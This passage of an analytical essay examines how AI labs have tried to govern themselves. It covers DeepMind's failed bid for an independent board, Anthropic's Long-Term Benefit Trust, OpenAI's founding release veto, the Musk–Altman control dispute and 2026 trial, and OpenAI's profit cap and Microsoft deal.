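Hassabis later told Mallaby why he had stopped trying to bind Google with formal arrangements. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can make safety "trustless".
2. Boards fail in a crisis, which is when people need them.
3. Lines drawn years in advance fall in the wrong place, because nobody can foresee how the technology will develop.
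4. So a person who cares about safety does better to earn the trust of those in charge and be in the room when they decide.

Every arrangement requires some trust, because somebody has to choose the directors and judges have to interpret the contracts. But an arrangement can reduce how much depends on any one person. Suppose two people must both approve a release, and each would wrongly approve a dangerous one 10% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will approve it only 1% of the time. Requiring both approvals also causes more delay. If each would also wrongly refuse a safe release 10% of the time, at least one will refuse it 19% of the time.

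The benefit shrinks when the two have the same employer or own the same shares, because they will tend to make the same mistakes. This is the usual argument for independent directors. It requires only that they reduce how much trust is needed, so Hassabis's point about perfect trustlessness does not refute it.

Gioino (2026) has better evidence on boards in a crisis. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* describes a paper by the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and a doctoral candidate, Idan Reiter, on companies that let the guardians of a social mission override investors. Gioino counts only three for-profit businesses that have tried this: the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

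When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. For two decades any disagreements stayed private. In 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that they would not renew the Israeli licensee's agreement. Seven American states sold pension-fund holdings worth almost $1 billion. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls. Unilever later spun off its ice-cream businesses.

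OpenAI's board gave way more quickly. It dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, then backed down after nearly all of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Fried writes that the directors "achieved the exact opposite of their mission", since Altman stayed and the board members who cared about safety left, but does not say they were wrong about Altman.

In both failures, admittedly a small sample, the directors had the legal right to decide but controlled little else that the company needed. Unilever owned the business, and OpenAI's staff had another employer waiting for them. DeepMind's proposed board would have had the same weakness, because six votes against Alphabet would not have provided the money for salaries.

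The OpenAI case complicates Hassabis's conclusion, however. Altman won because the staff and the main investor preferred him to the board, so personal influence beat formal power, as Hassabis would predict. But the directors had acted because they did not trust Altman, and a laboratory head with loyal staff is hard to dismiss even when he is wrong.

The objection to drawing lines in advance is a strong argument against the 2014 agreement on AGI. According to the *Book review*, AI companies seemed fairly cautious about releasing new models until OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT in response to a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch something similar. Once ChatGPT became popular, Mallaby writes, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". Few people would have called ChatGPT AGI, so a rule about AGI would not have applied to the release that did most to speed up the race.

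A board does not need to decide its limits years ahead, though, because directors with general authority over a company can judge each system when it is ready. The nine directors of an independent DeepMind could have debated how to respond to ChatGPT in the week it came out. Hassabis's point is an objection to contracts that take effect only when some future event occurs, but it gives little reason to reject the board he had spent years asking for.

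Some early limits also proved sensible. DeepMind's founders asked for a ban on military use in 2013, and thirteen years later Turner resigned from Google DeepMind over much the same limit. The founders' ban did not settle the matter because nobody outside Google could enforce it.

Personal influence still has considerable advantages. Outside directors know only what a company chooses to show them, while the head of its laboratory can see a dangerous project at the start. Executives may also consult a colleague they trust long before they would take a question to a formal board. Years of bargaining over control must have used up some of Google's good will. If so, the founders lost some of their personal influence by seeking a formal structure that Hassabis now thinks is less useful.

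Outsiders cannot check whether Hassabis's influence over Google is working. If he has talked the company out of something reckless, the public record may look much the same as if he had never tried. A director who loses a vote has at least forced the others to take one. An adviser who loses an argument can stay, and perhaps have to carry out the decision he opposed, or resign, which leaves the company without the person who was objecting.

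A lab head who tries to influence a company is also influenced by it. Five months after ChatGPT's release, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime", and said that OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn". The head of a company's AI lab feels competitive pressure as much as anyone there, and an independent director would probably feel it less. The reviewer worries instead that Hassabis wants both to do great science and to steer humanity's first encounter with superintelligence, which the reviewer considers a full-time job.

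Hassabis's approach also makes no provision for his own departure. A successor would inherit his job without the influence he gained by spending years winning Google's confidence. That influence is also lost when his counterparts at Google leave. Page ran Google when Hassabis sold DeepMind to it, but since the end of 2019 Hassabis has had to deal with Pichai, who had opposed letting DeepMind go. Suleyman, who pushed hardest for outside oversight, no longer works at DeepMind.

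He reached his view after Google had turned him down, so it is probably partly a lesson from experience and partly a way of making the best of a defeat.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's founders took the opposite approach and set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust, run by outside trustees. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document American companies file before selling shares to the public, describes the trustees as "financially disinterested". The trust holds one special share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds another special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

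According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, the trust chooses four of Anthropic's seven directors and the founders' share decides the other three. People who bought ordinary shares when the company went public in November 2026 hold some or all of the remaining 49.9%, depending on how many other holders there are, and cannot win a general vote against the founders.

| | DeepMind's proposed board | Anthropic's board |
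|---|---|---|
| Directors | 9 | 7 |
| Votes needed | 5 | 4 |
| Chosen by insiders or owners | 3 by DeepMind, 3 by Alphabet | 3, by a vote the founders control |
| Outside directors | 3 independents | 4, chosen by the trust |
| Extra votes the outside directors need | 2 | none |

On paper, then, Anthropic's outsiders have much more power than DeepMind's would have had, but there are complications in practice. Zinner notes that one of the trust's four seats has an additional approval requirement. The trust also has no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), so it acts mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. The directors it chooses must still make their own decisions.

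At Anthropic, outside directors have already lost their majority because a seat went unfilled. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous LessWrong writer loops (2026), reports that a director appointed by the company's trust resigned in May 2026 and that the trust had not replaced him by early October. For about five months, the board had three directors from the trust and three from shareholders, and the charter then in force allowed the chief executive, Dario Amodei, to break a tie.

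Accounts differ on who can terminate or overrule the trust. In June, Fried told Gioino that a supermajority of investors could terminate it. He approved, reasoning that trustees who can be removed will avoid going too far. In October, loops found no such power in the company's charter and supposed that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. After reading the October filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Such a coalition would be much like the one that brought Altman back to OpenAI. Anthropic is giving its employees a class of shares with voting rights only on certain limited matters.

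Unlike Hassabis, Anthropic's founders have planned for their own departure. Lichtenberg reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) that if most of them cannot agree on how to vote their special share, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the public's shares. The special share lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Reuters reported in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) that directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, an old defence against hostile takeovers. The trust's share has no expiry date.

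After that, much would depend on the trustees. Four of the five places were filled in October 2026. The chair, Neil Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national-security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. The trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and choose new trustees themselves. Before appointing anyone, they must notify a board committee that includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister.

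Nobody has seen the trust oppose the company when doing so would cost the company a lot of money. An earlier LessWrong post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that even a well-written agreement makes it hard to act against people with enormous financial incentives, and that after what happened at OpenAI, it would be dangerous to assume that real power in an AI company matches what is on paper. Fried prefers Anthropic's design to OpenAI's but concedes that it is untested, and he would want to see it work for 10 or 15 years.

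Google would not accept three of nine board seats at DeepMind, but it has accepted much less at Anthropic. It held 13.4% of Anthropic's stock after the company's offering and an accompanying private sale, in which Google paid about $10 billion, and its shares carry no vote on general matters. Hassabis was asking Google to give up control of a company it had bought, whereas Google never owned Anthropic outright and so had no such control to give up. Google and the other suppliers that invested have some hold over Anthropic through their contracts, which govern when it can draw on promised financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner adds that these rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

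## A nonprofit board that must approve releases: OpenAI's founding design

Unlike DeepMind's founders, who had to bargain with Google over every limit on Google's power, OpenAI's founders answered to no owner in 2015 and could write their own rules. They planned a nonprofit that would own what it invented, and a board that would have to consent before anyone released something dangerous. Within two years they were fighting over who would control the company they wanted to build next.

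### The argument for building first

Altman made the case for a new laboratory in a short email to Musk on May 25th, 2015, which appears in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. His reasoning was roughly this:

1. It is almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI.
2. So somebody will develop it.
3. It would be better if somebody other than Google did so first.
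4. A new laboratory could hire many of the 50 or so best researchers, and a nonprofit could hold the technology on behalf of the world.
5. So it may be a good idea to start one.

Altman suggested that Y Combinator might begin "a Manhattan Project for AI". Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

The first premise is only about whether AI can be stopped altogether. Even if it can't, people may be able to slow it down, and a new laboratory full of the best researchers would probably speed it up. Altman did not think regulation was hopeless, since he promised that the laboratory would support it, and in June he still planned to publish a letter about it once the project was under way.

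He gave no reason in the email for preferring somebody other than Google. Musk gave one in November, when he suggested the name Freemind to contrast with what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". That description was hard on Hassabis, who was himself trying to loosen Google's control over AGI. *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, Field's list of trial exhibits for The Verge, includes the exchange.

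A new competitor can also make everyone less careful. Suppose Google, with no serious rival, would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe by building AGI, and competition would raise this to 25%. Suppose a more careful newcomer would have a 10% chance. If the newcomer wins the race with probability *q*, the overall risk is 10*q* + 25(1 − *q*) per cent, which is below 20% only if *q* is more than one third. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that a newcomer needs a decent chance of winning, as well as good intentions, to justify joining a race.

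In December 2018, Musk estimated that without a dramatic change, OpenAI's chance of being relevant to Google was "0%. Not 1%." By that estimate, founding OpenAI to beat Google had been a mistake. He was too pessimistic, as OpenAI got the money it needed and was worth $852 billion by 2026.

The date of Altman's email also complicates two accounts of OpenAI's origin. The SpaceX meeting took place in August 2015, nearly twelve weeks after the email and seven weeks after Musk had agreed to a plan for governing the laboratory. Mallaby's account is that Musk and Hoffman double-crossed Hassabis with what they had heard at that meeting. Musk may have learned something useful about DeepMind there, and Hoffman may have decided there to help fund a competitor, but neither man got the idea of starting one from the meeting. Musk says OpenAI exists because Page called him a speciesist, but that quarrel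 also came after the email unless it happened in 2013, the earlier of the two reported dates.

### The second key

Altman sent Musk the plan on June 24th. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". When it was unclear what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Altman thought the person running the research team should probably not be one of them. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

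In October Altman proposed a Safety Board, with himself and Musk as the first two members. Three more people might join over the following year. Altman described the board as the "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous, presumably a reference to nuclear missiles, which two officers must launch together by each turning a key. OpenAI's managers would need the board's approval to release a dangerous system. Musk answered that governance was "critical" and that he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction.

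By November 20th, the plan had moved the second approval needed for a release to the ordinary board of directors. Altman now planned a Delaware nonprofit with himself, Musk and Sutskever as directors, who would elect two outsiders by majority vote. Its bylaws would bar anyone from releasing "any technology that potentially compromises the safety of humanity" without the board's consent. The researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule, so a researcher who ignored it might breach their contract.

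A separate Safety Board would have had one job, while directors also have to raise money and keep up with competitors, which gives them reasons to release things. Sutskever would have helped run the research and then voted on whether to release it. He and the other two founders would have held three of the five votes, so the two outsiders, whom the founders would have picked, could not have stopped them. On the nine-member board that DeepMind's founders wanted, neither side could have won without votes from independent directors.

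Altman also did not say who would decide that a technology was dangerous enough to need a vote. If the researchers decided, they could avoid a board vote by calling their work safe. But the rule was broader than DeepMind's agreement with Google because it covered more than AGI.

Musk's reply did not mention the consent rule. He wanted the laboratory to be independent of Y Combinator and thought it "probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit". (A C corp is an ordinary American company with shareholders.) In another email that month, he suggested an "independent, pure play 501c3", a tax-exempt charity. Each side in the later lawsuit could therefore cite a November 2015 email from Musk that supported its position.

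OpenAI's articles of incorporation, filed on December 8th, 2015, established a nonprofit "exclusively for charitable purposes" and not for anyone's private gain. In the passages that Field quotes, its purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Those passages don't include a Safety Board or a veto over releases. They may not be the original wording, because KTVU's *Live updates*, a blog on the 2026 trial, reports that OpenAI amended the document in 2022 to remove a commitment to open source, and they contain no such commitment. Altman had intended to put the consent rule in the bylaws, a separate document, so the founders may have adopted it there, but nobody mentions it again in the published emails from 2015.

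The founders did follow Altman's plan for pay, at least at first. In June he had proposed giving researchers shares in Y Combinator's start-ups, so that they could become rich without their wealth depending on what they built. By February 2016 the founding team received $275,000 a year and a small amount of Y Combinator stock, which they could exchange for a cash bonus or shares in SpaceX. Musk had complained that the stock "muddies the alignment of incentives", but it had the advantage that nobody would make more money by releasing a dangerous system early.

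### Giving the science away

In public, the founders emphasized openness more than board approval as a safeguard. In March 2016, Brockman wrote in answers for a Wired fact-checker that if many people had AI of about the same power, they could keep any one bad actor in check. However, a promise to release everything would conflict with the board's power to withhold dangerous work.

On January 2nd, 2016, the unnamed correspondent warned Musk that giving AI away would not "magically solve the safety problem", and linked to an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex that asked whether AI should be open. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders, and Sutskever summarised the essay for them within the hour. The essay was about a "hard takeoff", in which AI suddenly becomes far more capable. It argued that if a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything helps an unscrupulous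 person with a huge amount of hardware to build the unsafe one.

Sutskever did not try to refute this, and wrote that it would make sense to be less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI after it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

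This was a reasonable answer to the essay, but it undermined the argument that spreading AI widely would keep anyone from dominating. If OpenAI kept its most powerful methods to itself, outsiders would have no comparable AI to check it with and would have to rely on the board. Brockman partly admitted this to Wired, writing that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. The "Yup" is also awkward for Musk. Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026) reports that his lawyer told a jury ten years later that OpenAI had broken its founding commitments by failing to open-source its technology.

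### The fight over control

In 2017 the founders concluded that they needed much more money than donors were likely to give. In July Sutskever asked for an increase from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 and estimated that AGI would take less than $10 billion in hardware. Musk had already told associates at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that making OpenAI a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move". After meeting him on July 13th, Brockman reported that Musk thought a nonprofit had been right early on but might not be any longer, and that he and Sutskever agreed. OpenAI (2024) published Brockman's message and most of the negotiations that followed.

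On August 11th an OpenAI program beat the best human players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. Musk wrote that evening that it was "time to make the next step for OpenAI". That step was to be a for-profit company, and the founders spent six weeks discussing who would own and run it.

Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, recorded Brockman and Sutskever's concerns at the end of August. They would accept Musk having more control only if he gave the company more time. They asked whether there could be a way to overrule him "if literally everyone else disagreed". The one thing they insisted on was an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI, with a guarantee that power would be shared after the first two or three years. Musk found this "very annoying" and told Zilis to encourage them to start their own company. Around the same time,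 he agreed to keep withholding his usual $5 million quarterly donation.

They kept negotiating anyway. In September Brockman and Sutskever proposed that Musk get 51.2% of the shares and that they and Altman get 11.01% each. Zilis had told Brockman that Musk seemed fairly unwilling to go below 50–60%. Altman testified in 2026 that Musk had at first suggested 90%.

Sutskever also proposed a board on which Musk would have three seats and the other three founders one each. With three of the six votes, Musk could have blocked any decision but would have needed one more vote to pass one. He asked instead for four seats out of seven. He wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly", because he expected the board to grow to 12 members, or probably 16 if it ended up deciding the fate of the world. On a board of 16, his four seats would give him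 a quarter of the votes.

Under Musk's proposal, nobody could join the board unless all but one of the existing directors agreed. On a board of seven, any two directors could therefore keep a newcomer out, and Musk would have appointed four. As long as his appointees did what he wanted, he could have prevented the board from growing and kept his majority indefinitely. The other founders could also have blocked newcomers, but that would have left Musk in charge. Musk thought this would almost certainly not matter in practice, because in his experience good directors were reasonable and one person's vote was hardly ever decisive.

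Musk's wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation for the new venture on September 15th. Five days later Sutskever sent Musk a letter, signed by himself and Brockman, that ended the negotiations. They wrote that the proposed structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he did not want this, but they worried that he would change his mind as the company made progress. They cited his insistence on being chief executive, a job he said he hated. OpenAI was supposed to prevent "an AGI dictatorship" by Hassabis or anyone else, so they thought it was a bad idea to create a company in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose to.

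The argument is good, partly because it does not depend on Musk being a bad man. Anyone who would object to Hassabis having such power should object to a friend having it too. In the letter, the two men also admitted why they had taken so long to make the argument. The prospect of a financial return in two or three years had influenced them, and they had been ready to put off the question of long-term control while Altman "stood his ground". They also told Altman that they did not understand why he wanted to be chief executive so badly, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation.

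Musk answered nine minutes later. "Guys, I've had enough," he wrote, adding that he would not fund OpenAI again until they made a firm commitment to stay. Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

Two years earlier, Altman had wanted a rule that no dangerous technology could be released without the board's consent. In the published negotiations over the for-profit company, nobody suggested keeping it. In August Brockman and Sutskever had asked only for a way to overrule Musk when everyone else disagreed with him, which is close to the opposite of requiring a second party's consent.

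### Musk's exit, and two accounts of it

According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever in October that Musk wanted them to commit to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats, promising not to quit for a time and signing an agreement not to poach staff. They never accepted. Musk then tried to persuade them to merge OpenAI into Tesla, which would have given it an immediate budget of a billion dollars. In January 2018 he told them that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google" and that only a major expansion of OpenAI, Tesla's AI work or both could change this.

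Musk resigned as co-chair in February and said goodbye to the staff at a meeting on the 20th. Josh Achiam, an OpenAI employee, testified in 2026 that Musk had sounded as though he wanted to race to AGI because he was afraid of what others would do with it. Altman had made the same argument in 2015, but OpenAI was now one of the competitors. Achiam told Musk at the meeting that racing was unsafe, and Musk called him a jackass. Achiam's colleagues later gave him a golden trophy shaped like a jackass.

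Musk says he gave money to a charity and his co-founders used it to get rich. His best evidence is Brockman's private journal. On November 6th, 2017, Brockman wrote that he did not want to say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". "B-corp" was the founders' name for a public benefit corporation. He also wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out", and that converting the nonprofit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company with capped returns, and Musk had no stake in it.

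OpenAI's account is that Musk wanted a for-profit company too and left because he could not control it. Its best evidence is notes from a call in September 2017. Musk's lawyers quoted him in a court filing as insisting that OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor", but in the notes he was asking how to turn the nonprofit into "something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" but also a B-corp or C-corp. He also said the nonprofit should continue to exist in some form. OpenAI argues that in his journal Brockman was explaining to himself why he should not accept Musk's terms, and that nobody ever told Musk they had accepted them.

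The two accounts mostly fit together. The notes show that Musk did not object to a for-profit company as such, and the cut in the quotation makes his lawyers look bad. But the journal damages Brockman even when read in full. He expected Musk to say, "correctly", that they had not been honest with him about still wanting a for-profit company without him. Brockman knew in 2017 that something was wrong with what they were considering, and Musk had by then shown that he would have done much the same with himself in charge.

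### The dismissal of November 2023

The nonprofit's board faced its hardest test in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman as chief executive. He returned within a week, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

Some of their reasons came out at the 2026 trial, though KTVU's account of them relies largely on what Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, put to Altman. Molo said Sutskever had told the board in 2023 that Altman showed a consistent pattern of lying. He also said Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, and the former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley had accused Altman of dishonesty, including about OpenAI's safety processes. Altman disagreed with Molo's description but said there had "clearly" been "a breakdown of trust". He said he had not tried to deceive the board and felt bad about the misunderstandings.

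If the directors were right about Altman, a veto over releases would have been of little use to them, because they could not trust him to tell them what OpenAI was about to release. Dismissing him was a much cruder remedy. Altman told Musk in 2022 that the capped-profit structure also let the board cancel everyone's equity if safety required it, but it seems very unlikely that a board unable to enforce a dismissal would have cancelled its employees' shares.

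In 2023 the employees decided the outcome by threatening to leave for Microsoft. Musk had told Brockman and Sutskever in 2017 that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed because they thought that once OpenAI was on track to build AGI, the company would be much more important than any individual. The events of 2023 fit Musk's view better, although it took nearly all of the employees acting together.

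OpenAI had also abandoned Altman's original idea that researchers' wealth should not depend on what they built. By 2026 Achiam had a stake in OpenAI worth more than $50 million. Employees with stakes like that have a strong financial reason to oppose a board that might hold back a product or drive away investors. They may also have supported Altman because they liked him, or because the board had explained itself badly.

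The later board includes at least one safety specialist, Jeremy Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who joined in August 2024. He testified that in his experience OpenAI had not put profit above safety, and that about 200 people there worked on safety. He was a defence witness and a director of the organisation being sued, so his testimony is some evidence of how OpenAI works now, but not much evidence of what its board would do in a serious dispute with Altman.

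### The trial of 2026

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, and two claims against them went to the jury in Oakland, California, in May 2026. He accused them of breaching a charitable trust, a legal duty to use his $38 million in donations for their intended charitable purpose, and of unjust enrichment, or keeping gains they had no right to. He accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting.

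Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and undo OpenAI's 2025 reorganisation, which had turned the for-profit company into a public benefit corporation. Bloomberg reported that he was also seeking as much as $134 billion for OpenAI's nonprofit, while KTVU put the figure at about $150 billion. Musk's lawyers said he didn't want the money for himself. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told them they had to either drop the case or proceed on the understanding that he would receive the money.

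In his closing argument, Molo said that Musk had never opposed a for-profit subsidiary that supported the nonprofit. He argued that the subsidiary had taken over, and that the nonprofit had hired its first employees only a month before the trial. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy replied that Musk had put no restrictions on his donations, and Musk's former chief of staff, Sam Teller, testified that he had not heard of any. Eddy added that the nonprofit still controlled the company and had about $200 billion in assets. Molo compared this defence to a bank robber saying that he took $1 million but left $100 million behind.

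Eddy's figure shows that the nonprofit became rich, but not that it can stop a release. The trial was poorly suited to testing that, because Gonzalez Rogers ruled that the risk of human extinction was outside its scope, and Musk's claims were about what OpenAI had done with a charity's money and technology.

The nine jurors were advisory, so the judge could reject their verdict. According to MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict* (2026), the verdict form began with the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for suing. Musk had to have learned of the alleged breach after August 2021, three years before he filed the federal case. The Ringer (2026) reported that the deadlines were two years for one claim and three for the other.

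On May 18th, after less than two hours of deliberation, the jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict as her own and dismissed his claims. She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding. Under her instructions, a verdict clearing OpenAI also cleared Microsoft.

OpenAI won, but the jury answered only the questions about timing, as The Decoder (2026) noted from the verdict form. The jury did not decide whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI had breached one, or whether anybody had been unjustly enriched. The verdict therefore does not show that OpenAI kept its founding promises.

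The decision also shows how hard it is for a donor to hold a laboratory to its mission in court. OpenAI sent Musk an advance copy of its capped-profit announcement in March 2019, more than five years before the federal lawsuit. A donor may struggle to prove harm as soon as the structure changes, and may be too late to sue once the company is worth hundreds of billions of dollars. State attorneys general can also supervise a charity, and Eddy told the jury that two of them oversee OpenAI's nonprofit. California's attorney general had declined to join Musk's suit.

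Musk called the outcome a question of "WHEN they did it" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, because the ruling set "a precedent to loot charities", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. In Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, Shubha Ghosh, a law professor at Syracuse, says such rulings can very rarely be appealed because a deadline is usually a clear rule. In Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026), Shari Diamond of Northwestern University says that using an advisory jury helps to make the outcome look legitimate, but that its verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court. Musk would therefore have to show that Gonzalez Rogers herself was wrong about the deadline. If he succeeded, a court might still have to decide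 what OpenAI's founders had promised in 2015.

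## Limits on what investors can earn and own: OpenAI's profit cap and its terms with Microsoft

After Musk left in February 2018, OpenAI still needed more computing power than donors were likely to pay for, and as a nonprofit it had no shares to sell. In March 2019 its leaders announced OpenAI LP, a new "capped-profit" company that would take investors' money but limit what they could earn. OpenAI (2019) explained that no existing legal form struck the right balance between raising capital and serving the mission.

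### How the cap worked

A capped-profit company falls between a nonprofit, which can't pay out its profits, and a public benefit corporation, which has no limit on what its shareholders can earn.

A cap is a sum of money, so it is easier to check than a public benefit corporation's duty to weigh its purpose. But it doesn't determine how directors run the company, so OpenAI added rules about control. The nonprofit's board governed OpenAI LP. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the mission came first, even if they lost their whole stake. These agreements began with a warning in a large purple box. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes in OpenAI LP, and only directors without one could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

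OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. TechCrunch calculated on the day of the announcement that somebody who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that investor's share of the profits came to $1.5 billion, the nonprofit would get the other $500 million.

A stake bought at a fair price reaches 100 times its cost when the company's value has grown 100-fold. If the first investors valued OpenAI at $1 billion, their cap would take effect at $100 billion, and if they valued it at $3 billion, at $300 billion. Selling new shares to later investors raises the threshold, because an early investor whose share of the company has halved needs it to grow 200-fold. These valuations seemed very remote in 2019, but OpenAI was worth $500 billion by October 2025, so the first investors may have been close to their cap, or past it, when OpenAI abolished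 it.

In July 2019, Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told colleagues that OpenAI's profit cap was larger than 90% of public companies, and wrote, "I am not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". GeekWire reported both remarks after going through more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit.

Microsoft was not part of the first round, and OpenAI negotiated a separate cap with each later investor. The multiples fell over time, as OpenAI had said in 2019 that it expected. Altman said in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", according to a forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. In January 2023, a memo to Microsoft's board gave a target return of $92 billion on $13 billion invested, about seven times the investment.

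But a footnote in the memo raised the target by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, it would double in less than four years and reach about $570 billion in ten. The first year's increase, $18.4 billion, was nearly as much as OpenAI's revenue in 2025. An investor with a cap that rises this fast stops collecting only if the company pays out profits quickly, and OpenAI had reserved the right to reinvest all its cash instead.

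### How Microsoft came to invest

Hours after OpenAI launched in December 2015, Nadella noticed that Amazon's cloud business was among the donors and asked his team at Microsoft, "Did we get called to participate?" Microsoft sold OpenAI discounted computing the next year, mainly to win a famous customer from Amazon. According to an internal slide deck, the deal would have a "halo effect" for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and OpenAI, as a nonprofit, did not need to make a financial return.

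Microsoft's executives became less keen when OpenAI asked for more computing. In August 2017 Altman wanted about $300 million worth, at list prices, to train a team of programs to play Dota 2. Nadella wrote that he couldn't tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it might help Microsoft, according to Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026). Jason Zander, a cloud executive, called the cost a "non-starter", and OpenAI took the work to Google. In January 2018 the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, complained that OpenAI was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". The executives worried that OpenAI might move to Amazon, insult Azure as it left and then invent something important.

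On March 7, 2018, after hearing that OpenAI planned a commercial arm, Scott wrote, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" He couldn't imagine that they had paid for an open effort so that OpenAI could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back". Musk's lawyers emphasized this email. Scott testified in 2026, GeekWire reported, that he had been asking whether OpenAI was entitled to pursue its plans, and that the donor he had in mind was his friend Reid Hoffman. Later in 2018, at dinner with Altman, he learned that Hoffman was investing in the new company. That settled his worry about Hoffman, but Hoffman's approval isn't evidence about the donors who didn't know or approve.

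By June 2019 Scott had changed his mind about OpenAI's research. In *Thoughts on OpenAI*, an email to Nadella and Bill Gates, Scott (2019) admitted that he had been wrong to be "highly dismissive" while AI laboratories were competing at games. Google had since built a language model called BERT. Even with Google's design to copy, Microsoft needed about six months to train its own version because its infrastructure wasn't good enough. Meanwhile, Google had put BERT into its products and started on larger models. Scott thought Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning and was "very, very worried". Nadella forwarded the email to Hood the same day to explain why he wanted to do the deal.

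Gates wanted Microsoft to build its own AI. He disliked OpenAI's nonprofit structure, and Nadella recalled him warning, "you're going to burn this billion dollars" (Windows Central). Scott and Hood still asked Microsoft's board for $1 billion. They argued that a customer as demanding as OpenAI would show Microsoft what infrastructure it had to build, and that doing without OpenAI would be slow and risky. Hood expected most of the money from the deal to come from selling OpenAI computing power, and a cap on investment returns would not limit that income.

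Interest in OpenAI's technology and fear of Google drove the investment. Nobody in the emails gives OpenAI's limits on profit as a reason to invest, and the limits come up as an oddity or an objection, though much of Scott's email is still blacked out. The new structure made the deal possible, because Microsoft could not have bought a stake in a charity. Microsoft's executives paid close attention to governance when the company's money was involved.

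Microsoft got no seat on the nonprofit's board. But major decisions, including mergers, payouts and changes to OpenAI's structure, required the approval of partners who had contributed a majority of the capital. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so it could veto any of these decisions, even a merger with a safety-minded competitor, which OpenAI had said it was willing to consider. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that the company had never refused a request. That is weak evidence of restraint, because OpenAI had little reason to ask for things it expected Microsoft to refuse.

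Microsoft's influence also went beyond the contract. While Altman was negotiating his return in November 2023, he asked Nadella and Scott about possible directors. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business, and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to competitors. He testified that OpenAI could have ignored him, according to GeekWire. Legally it could have, but Microsoft had just offered to hire OpenAI's entire staff.

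### The licence that stopped at AGI

OpenAI also limited what Microsoft could use. Under the 2019 deal, Microsoft became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling only "pre-AGI" technology. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license anything, and would refuse if a licence went against its mission.

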